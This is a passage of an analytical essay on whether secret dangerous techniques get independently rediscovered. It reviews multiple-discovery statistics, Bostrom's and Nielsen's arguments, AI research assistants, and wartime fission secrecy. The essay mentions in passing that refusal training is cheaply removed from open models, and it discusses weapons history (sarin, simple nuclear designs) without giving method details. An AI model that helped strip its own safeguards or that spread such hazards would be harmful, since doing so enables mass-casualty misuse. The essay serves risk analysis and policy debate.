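# Access to AI research tools and the independent discovery of dangerous techniques

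## The argument from independent discovery

Scientists and inventors often arrive at the same result without knowing of each other's work. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each worked out evolution by natural selection before either had read the other's account, and historians of science have collected many more cases. A discovery that two or more people or groups make independently is usually called a multiple, and one with only one discoverer on record is a singleton.

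Multiples have a bearing on policy because some discoveries are dangerous. A dangerous technique, in the sense used here, is a method that would let a small group cause very large harm, or that would make an existing weapon much easier to obtain. If discoveries tend to repeat, a scientist who finds such a technique and tells nobody may only have postponed its spread. AI research assistants (AI systems that can do substantial parts of research, such as proposing hypotheses, writing proofs or searching code for flaws) look likely to shorten the postponement. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

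1. Most important discoveries have more than one independent discoverer.
2. Dangerous discoveries are no exception.
3. AI research assistants multiply the number of capable searchers.
4. So somebody will soon find any given dangerous technique, whatever its first finder keeps secret.
5. So withholding dangerous knowledge is futile.

Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims. Step 4 goes further by adding the word "soon" and moving from "most" discoveries to "any given" one. Step 5 adds a value judgement, because a secret that holds for five years is a failure only if nobody could have used that time.

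### Four things "inevitable" can mean

Someone who calls a dangerous discovery inevitable may mean that somebody will find it eventually, or within a stated period such as twenty years. They may instead mean that it will reach a person who would misuse it, or that such a person will use it successfully. In practice, some of these claims can be true when others are false, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

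The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, retells how Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a way to make a bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and then worked out a design himself. Taylor had revealed only that such a design was possible, and this knowledge of feasibility seems to have been a large part of what Zimmerman needed. Yet as far as anyone knows, nobody has built a bomb this way. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, suggests that the obstacle is the supply of fissile material.

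Some members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which Nielsen also discusses, tried to bring about an apocalypse, without much success. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including some trained scientists. By one historian's account, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. Its members did not have to discover sarin, because others had done so long before. People can misuse a technique they have read about, so the third sense of "inevitable" depends on leaks and publication as well as on rediscovery, which means independently finding a result that already exists but is secret or unknown to the second finder.

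### The completion conjecture and the urn of inventions

The broadest version of the claim that a technique will eventually be discovered is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, conjectured that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture also appears in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. On this view, research priorities affect when and in what order humanity obtains these capabilities, but not which ones it eventually obtains. Even if nobody funds work on a capability, the conjecture implies that researchers will reach it indirectly, or that general progress will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

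Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, whatever the effort. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even while research continues elsewhere. He also allowed that a reader could find the conjecture plausible without thinking it strictly true. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture*, a short reference entry, omits the words "important" and "basic", which makes its claim stronger than the original.

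The conjecture gives the argument from independent discovery only limited support. It sets no date, and because it concerns capabilities, a different method with the same effect would satisfy it. A single discoverer is also enough to make it true, so it doesn't imply that anyone else would find the same technique. The mechanism behind the conjecture is still relevant to the argument. If general progress keeps making nearby problems easier, a result that required exceptional talent in one decade may be within reach of a good student in a later one.

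Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom left open whether the urn holds one, but he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

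Bostrom's main illustration is a counterfactual history. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Suppose he had also seen that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a few common materials. He would want his colleagues to stop publishing, but to persuade them he would have to explain why, which would spread the secret. Suppose he then got the American government to ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. Students expelled from the field would guess at the reason. Some would guess right, and some of those would boast about it. An opponent of the ban might publish, employees would let things slip, and spies would carry the secret abroad. Even without a leak, scientists in other countries would find the method independently. Bostrom concludes that the secret would get out "sooner or later – probably sooner".

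Only two of these routes, the guessing students and the foreign scientists, are rediscovery, and the students have help, because they can infer from the ban that there is something to find. The rest are leaks, which better security can slow. The story also stipulates that the method is very easy, and its conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. Real nuclear weapons needed material that was hard to make, and Bostrom counted only nine states that had them seventy-three years after Hiroshima. A thought experiment cannot show how many dangerous techniques resemble the imaginary case more than the real one, so that question needs evidence.

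How easy a technique must be before it threatens civilization depends on how much harm it can do. Bostrom imagined a five-person team of moderate skill that works for a year and produces one small, bulky nuclear device. Civilization might well survive in a world where that was possible. If the same team could instead produce a biological agent able to kill billions, he thought civilization would probably fall within a few years. A single success with such an agent would be enough to cause that collapse, so the third and fourth senses of "inevitable" become much easier to satisfy.

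On secrecy, Bostrom came close to accepting step 4 of the argument but rejected step 5. He called censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because it cannot prevent independent rediscovery. But he disagreed with scientists who say their work makes no difference because somebody else will develop the technology anyway. He argued that each researcher has at least some effect on when a discovery arrives, and that a researcher who had none would be wasting their time and should stop for that reason. A delay of a month could matter if the technique carries a substantial risk every month until defences exist. A new technique may also be usable only by specialists at first, and a few years of this would allow time to screen them and prepare for wider access. He therefore favoured slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, even assuming that all of them eventually arrive.

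### Recipes for ruin

Nielsen calls the worst cases "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. Nielsen thinks it is a weak argument against the existence of such recipes that nature or accident would have hit on one by now. Even over billions of years, chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can go straight to the promising ones. Dangerous weapons mostly come from searches guided by better understanding.

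That is why AI worries Nielsen. His 2025 talk assumes artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. People will want such systems to find truths, because useful truths bring enormous benefits. But deep understanding serves harmful ends as well as good ones. Quantum mechanics helped produce modern semiconductors and molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, open-source groups and companies will disagree about which requests it should refuse, and removing the refusals from an open model has proved cheap. Nielsen concludes that ASI might rapidly uncover recipes for ruin that people would otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never found.

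The last clause is hard to reconcile with the completion conjecture and with step 1 of the argument. If some recipes would have stayed in the urn forever without AI, they were never inevitable in any of the four senses, and AI makes their discovery likely. Nielsen's case therefore depends on search improving so much that past rates of discovery no longer predict future ones well, rather than on the history of multiples. If search does improve that much, a low historical rate would give little comfort.

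The objection Nielsen takes most seriously is that societies have usually handled dangerous inventions as they came, through law enforcement, treaties and controls on equipment, and would have AI to help them. He grants that this will keep working in the short term, but doubts that it can survive a sudden jump in capability. A reply to Bostrom on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, questions an earlier step, the common claim that small groups are becoming able to do more damage through weapons, germs or hacking. Its author had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. It is fair to ask for that data, though the lack of a trend in past damage would not rule out a black ball.

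There is also some reason to doubt that dangerous discoveries are "no exception". Nielsen mentions mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which some scientists fear could overwhelm immune defences. Several of the researchers who had been working towards them published a warning in *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Such restraint removes capable researchers from the area where a rediscovery would do most harm, but it also draws attention to that area.

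### AI research assistants at the end of 2026

The AI systems in use in December 2026 fall short of what Nielsen assumes, but they already do a good deal of research. They write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are less reliable at inventing research methods and judging which proposals are worth pursuing. More than a billion people use AI, and the strongest public models are available to ordinary paying customers, though the laboratories withhold stronger ones. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are some months behind. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) puts the open-source community's knowledge of research methods "perhaps several months behind the frontier"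 and proposes to limit the spread of methods by securing what the leading groups know, which assumes that secrecy is still of some use.

Wide access does not necessarily produce many independent searchers, because most users are not looking for anything dangerous, and those who are may share the same blind spots if they use the same model. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists two risks that the argument tends to merge: powerful AI may spread to many actors, including terrorists, and advanced AI may enable new technologies for which the world is unprepared. The spread of AI affects who can search for dangerous techniques, while new technologies affect which techniques there are to find. A model with no direct harmful use can still add searchers if it helps more groups develop their own advanced AI.

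### The arithmetic of rediscovery

"Soon" needs a number. Let *r* be the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else finds a given result. The chance that nobody finds it in one year is 1 − *r*. If the rate stays constant and the years are independent, the chance that nobody finds it in *T* years is (1 − *r*)^*T*. The chance of at least one rediscovery is therefore

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

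At a rate of 2.5% a year, the chance of another independent discovery within twenty years is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. At 10% a year, it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The average time between the first discovery and the next independent one is 1/*r*, where *r* is the annual rate, so it is forty years at 2.5% and ten years at 10%.

With any constant rate of discovery *r* above zero, the chance of discovery approaches certainty given enough time. The claim that a technique would "eventually" be discovered therefore assumes almost nothing beyond a nonzero rate, and the real disagreement is about the size of *r* over a period that people care about. A real rate would also change, rising as the surrounding science advanced. A long run of failures would suggest that the problem was harder than people had assumed.

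The two examples differ less than they appear to. Suppose four times as many people search, each as able as before and each independent of the rest. A rate of 2.5% then becomes 1 − 0.975^4, or about 9.6%. That increase is enough to turn a secret that would probably last twenty years into one that probably would not. The result depends on the searches being independent, since four people who ask the same AI system the same question may count for little more than one.

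The formula also distinguishes the chance of discovery from the chance of misuse. At the 10% rate, if one finder in a hundred would misuse the result (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of a malicious rediscovery is 0.1% a year, or about 2% over twenty years. This assumes that none of the other ninety-nine publish, because even one well-meaning finder who does can make the technique available to everyone.

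### Evidence for and against each premise

Counts of repeated discovery bear on step 1 if they are drawn from a fair sample of discoveries rather than a list of famous coincidences. Even in a fair sample, singletons, or discoveries credited to only one person or group, are hard to interpret. Other people stop looking for a result once it is published, so several of them may have been close to finding it. A large share of singletons among results that stayed unpublished for decades would weaken the premise far more than a large share among results published promptly.

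Testing step 2 requires cases in which someone kept a dangerous or secret result quiet and later records show whether anyone else found it, and how much later. The premise would hold if dangerous results were rediscovered as often and as quickly as ordinary ones. Long delays, or second finders who had been told that a solution existed, would count against it. Bostrom noted that attempts to suppress scientific information look ineffective, but that the truly successful ones would not necessarily become public. Known cases will therefore tend to make secrecy look less effective than it is.

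The best test of step 3 would be whether AI systems from different developers reach the same new result without access to each other's work. If the systems succeed and fail on the same problems, they would add fewer independent searchers than their number suggests. To test step 4, researchers could measure the lag in a single field before and after capable AI arrived. A fall from decades to months would be evidence for "soon", which the earlier steps don't establish.

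Step 5 can fail even if all the others hold. It would count against this step if defenders had used a period of secrecy to repair a flaw or prepare a countermeasure before the second finder arrived, or if the second finder had also kept quiet. Cases where nobody used the time would support the claim that secrecy is futile, at least for those secrets.

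## How often discoveries are made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. They had searched scientists' biographies, correspondence and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901, as Kelly (2010) recounts in *Convergence*. Kelly's own examples include the planet Neptune, whose existence two scientists predicted separately in 1846, and the liquefaction of oxygen, which more than one chemist achieved within about a month.

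By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 264 cases of multiple discovery. In a passage that Whitty (2018) quotes in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Merton wrote that singletons, or discoveries made only once, are "the exception requiring distinctive explanation" and that all scientific discoveries are potential multiples. On this view, someone else would usually have made the same discovery if the first finder had not published it. Merton also pointed out that people had repeatedly discovered the theory of multiple discovery itself since at least the early nineteenth century.

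A list of matches cannot show whether Merton was right, because it doesn't give the total number of discoveries. The 264 multiples could come from a thousand discoveries or from a million. The compilers also worked from the records of scientists who were considered worth a biography. The thesis itself is hard to test, since any discovery with one finder can count as a multiple that was forestalled, and Merton himself called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis".

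### The Poisson model

In the 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price saw that the number of times each discovery on Merton's list had been made might reveal something about the discoveries missing from it. He imagined a tree with 1,000 apples and 1,000 blindfolded men, each of whom grabs an apple at random. Some apples are grabbed by several men, some by one, and some by none. The apples stand for possible discoveries, and each grab stands for one researcher's success.

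The chance that a particular man misses a particular apple is 999/1,000. The chance that all thousand miss it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. More generally, when many people each have a small chance of making a discovery, the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution. If μ is the average number of successes per possible discovery, the chance that exactly *k* people make a given one is

μ^*k* × e^(−μ) / *k*!

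In Price's orchard, μ is one, so the formula gives 37% for no finder, 37% for exactly one, and 26% for two or more. Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, 264 would be multiples, the same as Merton's total. Price could choose the size of the orchard, so the matching total does not show that his model is right. The test is whether the model also predicts how many discoveries had two finders, how many had three, and so on.

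| Independent finders | Discoveries on Merton's list | Poisson model, 1,000 possible discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 |

The model fits well up to four finders, but its implications are awkward for Merton. If the model is right, researchers missed more than a third of what they could have found, and only about 42% (26 out of 63) of the discoveries they did make were multiples. A long list of multiples is therefore compatible with most discoveries having one finder and many possible discoveries having none. The result is sensitive to μ, though. With twice as many equally able and independent searchers, μ would be two, and the share missed would drop to 14%.

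The model fails in the bottom row of the table. Eleven of Merton's discoveries had six or more finders, while the model predicts fewer than one. The psychologist Dean Simonton later tested the Poisson model on larger collections, the biggest of which holds 1,434 multiples. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) reanalyzed both men's data in *Is Science Inevitable?* and found a long tail in each, meaning far more discoveries with many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts. They found the same in 880 cases from a database of protein structures and in 624 cases they collected themselves.

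Li and colleagues built their own collection starting from 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced older work. A paper displaces its most-cited reference when later authors cite the new paper and no longer cite that reference. Papers that displaced the same reference count as a multiple discovery. For example, papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each displaced Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness.

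Li and colleagues conclude, as Merton did, that breakthroughs are inevitable. This seems too strong, because a distribution of how many times each discovery was made leaves out the results that nobody found, and two papers can displace the same paper without being independent discoveries. For example, they pair the 1953 paper on the structure of DNA by James Watson and Francis Crick with the one by Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

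The long tail suggests that discoveries differ a lot in how many people are likely to make them. This variation increases the number that everyone misses. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all possible discoveries are made 0.1 times on average and the other half 1.9 times, so that the overall mean is still one. About 29% are then multiples, hardly more than before, but the share that everyone misses rises from 37% to 53% because so many of the successes repeat the same popular results.

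### Studies with a denominator

Several researchers have since taken a whole population of projects, papers or patents and asked how many had a duplicate. The economist Matt Clancy collects most of these studies in *How common is independent discovery?*

The oldest evidence is a survey that the sociologist Warren Hagstrom ran in the spring of 1966. Of the 1,947 academic scientists and mathematicians who took part, 63% said they had been beaten to a result at least once in their careers, and 16% said more than once. Career totals depend on how many projects a person takes on, so the share who had already been beaten on their current project, 1.2%, is more useful here. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average and doubles the figure, which gives about 2.5% per project. This estimate depends on the scientists' own judgement of whether a rival's work was the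 same as theirs.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses deposit records from structural biology, so it does not rely on scientists' memories. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until publication, usually two to six months later. When two teams have both deposited the same protein before either structure becomes public, neither can have copied the other's published result. Of 67,297 structures from 1999 to 2017, just under 5% were in such a race, and about 2.9% of projects lost one. In 2013, for instance, teams in Irvine and Leiden deposited the same enzyme complex a week apart. The data also include finished work that never reached a journal, which most other studies cannot count.

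The 2.9% covers only the last few months of a project. Hill and Stein also looked for teams that had collected their data but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Among the cases with usable dates, they found 1,778 such teams, compared with 979 that lost after depositing. Teams that gave up before depositing never appear in the database.

Studies that compare texts or citations cover more research, but they can't easily establish whether two papers report the same thing. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for technical words that entered that field in several papers in the same year. According to Clancy, 197 (5.6%) of the 3,488 new words that later reappeared had entered this way, though some of the papers share authors. Painter and colleagues examined five words closely and judged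 19 of the 22 papers that introduced them to be independent. But a shared word is a weak sign of a shared discovery. For example, two of the papers count as simultaneous innovations because they introduced "triglyceride", but one is about lung development in rats and the other is about metabolic disease in Samoans.

The management scholar Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite side by side, and found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or roughly 0.03%. The true rate of repeat discovery must be higher, because his method works only for papers with enough citations and enough citing articles available in full. Clancy can't tell how many papers qualify, but thinks the rate is well below 3% unless fewer than one in a hundred do.

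Automated matching also produces false positives. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, identified 18,417 pairs of physics papers from the same year whose later influence looked most alike. They then read the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. Thirty-four reported independent simultaneous discoveries, 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers, and 16 fit neither description.

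*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) follows the same approach for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The filters reduced 483,809 candidate pairs to 162. Four of these were on the same topic, and further checking confirmed one as a multiple discovery. The suggested explanation is that AI researchers post their papers online straight away, so a second group reads the first group's work and cites it instead of finishing the same work unaware. If so, the low count may reflect quick publication rather than a lack of rivals, and it would be a poor guide to how often discoveries are repeated when the first group doesn't publish.

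Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013, American law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. It issued 1,329 interference decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with 6.3 million successful applications and gets a duplication rate of about 0.02%, even counting every decision as a true duplicate.

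Interferences give close to a minimum rate of duplicate discovery, because they required two parties to apply for a patent and the patent office to notice the clash. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, examiners cited about 14% over the following decade when they rejected a later application as not new. Many of those applications overlapped only in part with the earlier patent, so Clancy reduces the figure to at most 8% per decade, or about 0.8% a year. That figure surely includes some applicants who had seen the earlier patent and applied anyway, but it leaves out people who did not apply because a search turned it up.

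A rule change at the patent office also bears on Merton's idea of forestalling. In 2000 the office began to publish applications after 18 months instead of keeping them secret until it granted a patent, which could take years. Clashing applications then fell by 5–15%. So some people duplicate a result only because they cannot see the earlier work, but in this case they account for a modest share of the overlap.

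### From one year to twenty

None of these studies measures how long it takes someone else to make a discovery that the first finder keeps secret. Others normally stop looking once a discovery is published, so direct measurements are scarce outside software flaws, which finders often keep to themselves. Clancy therefore estimates the delay from cases of simultaneous discovery. He assumes that the first finder drops the idea and that the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then 54–67%. If a project takes two years rather than one, the 2–3% chance applies to each two-year period, and the chance of no rediscovery after twenty years rises to 74–82%.

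It is just as easy to raise the estimate. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the risk over a few months rather than a year. If the typical window is four months and the risk stays constant, the annual rate is a little over 8%, and the chance of rediscovery within twenty years is about 83%. That is probably too high, because rival teams often start from the same new technique or earlier paper and finish close together, so the risk should fall afterwards. Still, one good study can support the conclusion that a secret will probably last twenty years or that it probably won't, depending on an assumption nobody has checked.

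The constant rate is the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose that half of all results have a 5% chance of rediscovery each year and the other half have almost none, which still averages 2.5%. The chance that a randomly chosen result is rediscovered within twenty years is then 32% rather than 40%, and it never exceeds 50%. The longer a result goes without being rediscovered, the more likely it is to belong to the half with almost no chance of rediscovery.

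The rate of rediscovery can also jump. Whitty describes "unlocking" ideas in mathematics, after which several people can reach a result that nobody could reach before. Bernhard Riemann outlined a way to prove the prime number theorem in 1859, and two mathematicians independently proved it in 1896. An advance on the gaps between primes in 2005 led to two further independent breakthroughs in 2013. If the rate starts at 2.5% a year and doubles every five years, the chance of rediscovery within twenty years is about 87%, almost the same as at a steady 10% a year.

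Some results are also rediscovered after long neglect. In 1979 two mathematicians independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, and most of the theorem turned out to be in a book that Camille Jordan had published in 1870. One explanation is that hardly anyone had a use for it until other work made it valuable. Whitty also suspects that results which depend on very elaborate theory are less likely to be duplicated, because few people can use that theory and they tend to coordinate. His example is a 1998 graph-theory proof that exists only in one doctoral dissertation, and he thinks a simultaneous proof was very unlikely.

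A single rediscovery rate for all of science is therefore not very useful. A better estimate for a particular result would start from who has the means to find it and a reason to look.

### Results that people can see coming

Structural biology is again the best place to test this. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before they began, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. They report that structures predicted to attract more citations drew more competition, and that teams finished them faster and did poorer work on them. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

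More competition means more duplicate discoveries. Papers on structures that were in a race averaged 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest. When Hill and Stein limited the sample to projects resembling a very promising one aimed at a top journal, the share that lost a late race rose from 2.9% to 8.1%. (The structural biologists they surveyed put the risk for such a project at 27%, so people in a competitive field may badly overestimate how many rivals are about to finish.) Similarly, highly cited scientists in Hagstrom's survey were more likely to report that somebody had beaten them, and in the patent data, examiners cited valuable patents more often against later applicants.

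Clancy suggests that the annual chance of rediscovery for an important paper might be 10% rather than 2–3%, which would make rediscovery within twenty years very likely. He concludes that science's central discoveries would be made again if they were lost, but that many of the lesser ones would not. He worries that important discoveries may be an exception when their importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people will have been looking for them.

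For dangerous techniques, this distinction probably matters more than the average rate. A method that would make a known weapon much easier to obtain is obviously valuable to anyone who wants that weapon, so it resembles the crowded proteins. But perhaps nobody else is looking for a hazard that turns up as a by-product of unrelated research. The law professor Mark Lemley observes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that the few important inventions that were truly made only once often came from an accident or experimental error.

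Lemley also writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that nearly all had two or more independent inventors at about the same time. A more careful count, in the writer Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), gives a lower figure. Potter looked up the history of about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. In 105 cases (55%) he found some kind of multiple effort, including by people who only described a workable mechanism or who seriously tried to build one and failed. In 72 cases (38%) more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries, none of whom knew of the others.

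Whether "most" important inventions are multiples depends on whether failed attempts count. They should count for something in a forecast, since a serious attempt shows that somebody was looking in the right place and might have succeeded later. But Potter set no limit on the time between efforts. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, more than twenty years before Bell Labs filed for its own, and he almost certainly could not have built one with the materials of the day. Potter counts this as a multiple, although a gap that long would give someone trying to keep a secret two decades before anyone else made the discovery.

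Potter chose inventions that turned out to matter, which are also the ones whose failed rivals historians have recorded. Both facts make his figures higher than those for an ordinary patent. He suggests the figures may ease Clancy's worry, because the sample includes inventions whose importance nobody saw at the time. He admits this is weak evidence, because he did not separate those inventions from the rest.

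### What counts as the same discovery

*Multiple Discovery* (Ione, 1999) gives a standard definition, which requires only that two or more people independently express a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. The number of discoveries that count as multiples therefore depends on how similar they must be. The economist Jacob Schmookler complained in the 1960s that lists of multiples confuse a class of inventions with a particular one. Potter lists together the steam turbines that Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons each built in the 1880s, but notes that they were of different types.

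The historian Thomas Kuhn raised a related doubt about one of the most famous multiples, the conservation of energy, which is usually credited to several scientists of the mid-nineteenth century. In his view, the experimental and conceptual pieces of the theory appeared quickly and untidily in different places and were put together only afterwards, so this was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". Historians who look back from the finished theory see one discovery made by several people, although those people had been working on different things.

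Whitty responds by looking at smaller units. A theorem has an exact statement, so it is easier to tell whether two people proved the same one. Kazimierz Kuratowski found the condition that determines whether a network can be drawn on a page without its lines crossing, and so did Orrin Frink and Paul Smith in the United States at about the same time. The sequence now called the Bernoulli numbers appeared in a posthumous book by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland a year later. Two historians of mathematics who looked into possible contacts between the two cultures consider the match a coincidence. Protein structures found independently can also match closely. The Leiden team wrote that its rivals' arrangement of the two molecules was "essentially identical with ours", and Hill and Stein's main results hold up when they compare only the most closely matching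 proteins.

The objection therefore removes some cases from the lists, but not all of them. How strictly to count repeat discoveries also depends on the purpose. Schmookler wanted to know whether a particular invention would have appeared without its inventor. Someone who fears a weapon cares mainly about what it can do, so a second design that works differently but kills as many people matters just as much. For that purpose, Schmookler's distinction matters less, and counting only identical designs would understate the danger. Kuhn's point still applies, because someone who has only one piece of a method cannot yet use it.

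Independence can also be defined more or less strictly. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that arrived at similar mathematics for systems close to an abrupt change, from power grids to traffic jams. Between six and twelve of them qualify as convergent discoveries, depending on the definition, and even the best cases come with qualifications. The neuroscientists, for instance, had cited a physicist who worked on the same ideas. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock apparently started only after he had obtained a sample of Goodyear's product and worked backwards from it, so a study of secrecy should count this case as a leak.

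### Scientific communities that lost contact

If discoveries were as inevitable as Merton believed, two communities of scientists that lost touch should keep finding the same things. War and politics have separated scientific communities more than once, though none of these separations was a clean test of the idea.

The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and international conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped. The economists Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that citations to work from the other side fell by 85% relative to the pre-war share. They also compared paper titles. Before 1914, an American paper's title was about as similar to the closest titles from Germany and its allies as to the closest American ones. A gap then opened and widened every year until the war ended,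 and it did not fully close afterwards. Titles indicate only what people were working on, but that is enough to show that the two sides' research topics diverged within four years.

The Cold War separated researchers for much longer. Clancy draws on a study by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran of how the Soviet Union's collapse affected American mathematics. Over four decades, Andrei Kolmogorov had built a school in Moscow that worked on subjects American mathematicians had studied very little for their number. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply once contact resumed.

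However, some of the most important results were found on both sides of the Iron Curtain. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved a theorem that became the foundation of the modern theory of hard computational problems, and Leonid Levin proved a roughly equivalent result in Moscow at about the same time. In the mid-1950s, Americans and Czechoslovaks separately proved a central theorem about flows through networks. Clancy also notes that the arrival of so much Soviet work after 1990 had no obvious large effect on the amount or quality of American mathematics. That might be because the Americans already had their own versions of the best results, or had seen the Soviet ones earlier.

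An experiment described in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) may help explain the mixed record. Douglas Guilbeault, Andrea Baronchelli and Damon Centola asked groups of people to invent categories for unfamiliar things, and large groups that had no contact with one another arrived at very similar systems. Those groups all received the same task, whereas isolated scientists choose their own. Much of the divergence in both wars seems to come from this choice rather than from an inability to solve the other side's problems. Isolation should therefore do much less to prevent rediscovery when both sides care about the same problem.

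Clancy proposes taking the 100 most cited Soviet mathematics papers that stayed unknown abroad and counting how many had a counterpart in the West. This test would provide stronger evidence than these anecdotes. Physics has something closer to such a test in the Second World War, when several countries were working on nuclear fission in secret and separate groups found the same reactor formula six times.

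## Nuclear fission and reactor theory under secrecy, 1939–1945

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Within weeks, the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out what was happening. If this splitting, or fission, released neutrons, those might split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction could power an engine or a bomb. War began in Europe nine months after the discovery.

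Physicists in several countries therefore started from the same published result and faced the same problem, then lost contact with one another in stages. Scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission when the war began in September 1939, and the Americans stopped in mid-1940. Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, counts about 90 "piles" (early reactors and the test assemblies that preceded them) in six countries by the end of 1946, including about 60 in the United States and 20 in Germany. This may be the best natural experiment on rediscovery, but it was not a clean one, because the groups had all read the same prewar papers and the only Soviet pile drew on an American design that spies had obtained.

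Nobody could have kept fission itself secret for long. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how laboratories in Copenhagen, New York, Washington, Baltimore, Berkeley and Paris confirmed it within weeks. Most of these teams already knew what to look for, which helped greatly. Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, read about fission in a newspaper and observed it the next day. His student Philip Abelson had already been studying uranium under neutron bombardment. Their colleague Robert Oppenheimer first offered a proof that fission was impossible, but then saw the signals himself and was soon talking about bombs.

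### The attempt of spring 1939

Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of an element that could sustain one. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves, but leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and scientific secrecy improper. By December 1938 he had given up, and he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He heard about fission a few weeks later and cancelled the withdrawal.

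In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened next. Szilard, now in New York, wanted to find out whether fission released neutrons and to keep the answer from Germany. He approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" According to Szilard's reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10%. The physicist Isidor Rabi objected that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

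On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, the other physicist he thought most likely to look for neutrons from fission. He warned that the Americans might decide to withhold results, and promised to cable if they did. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own work on fission but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

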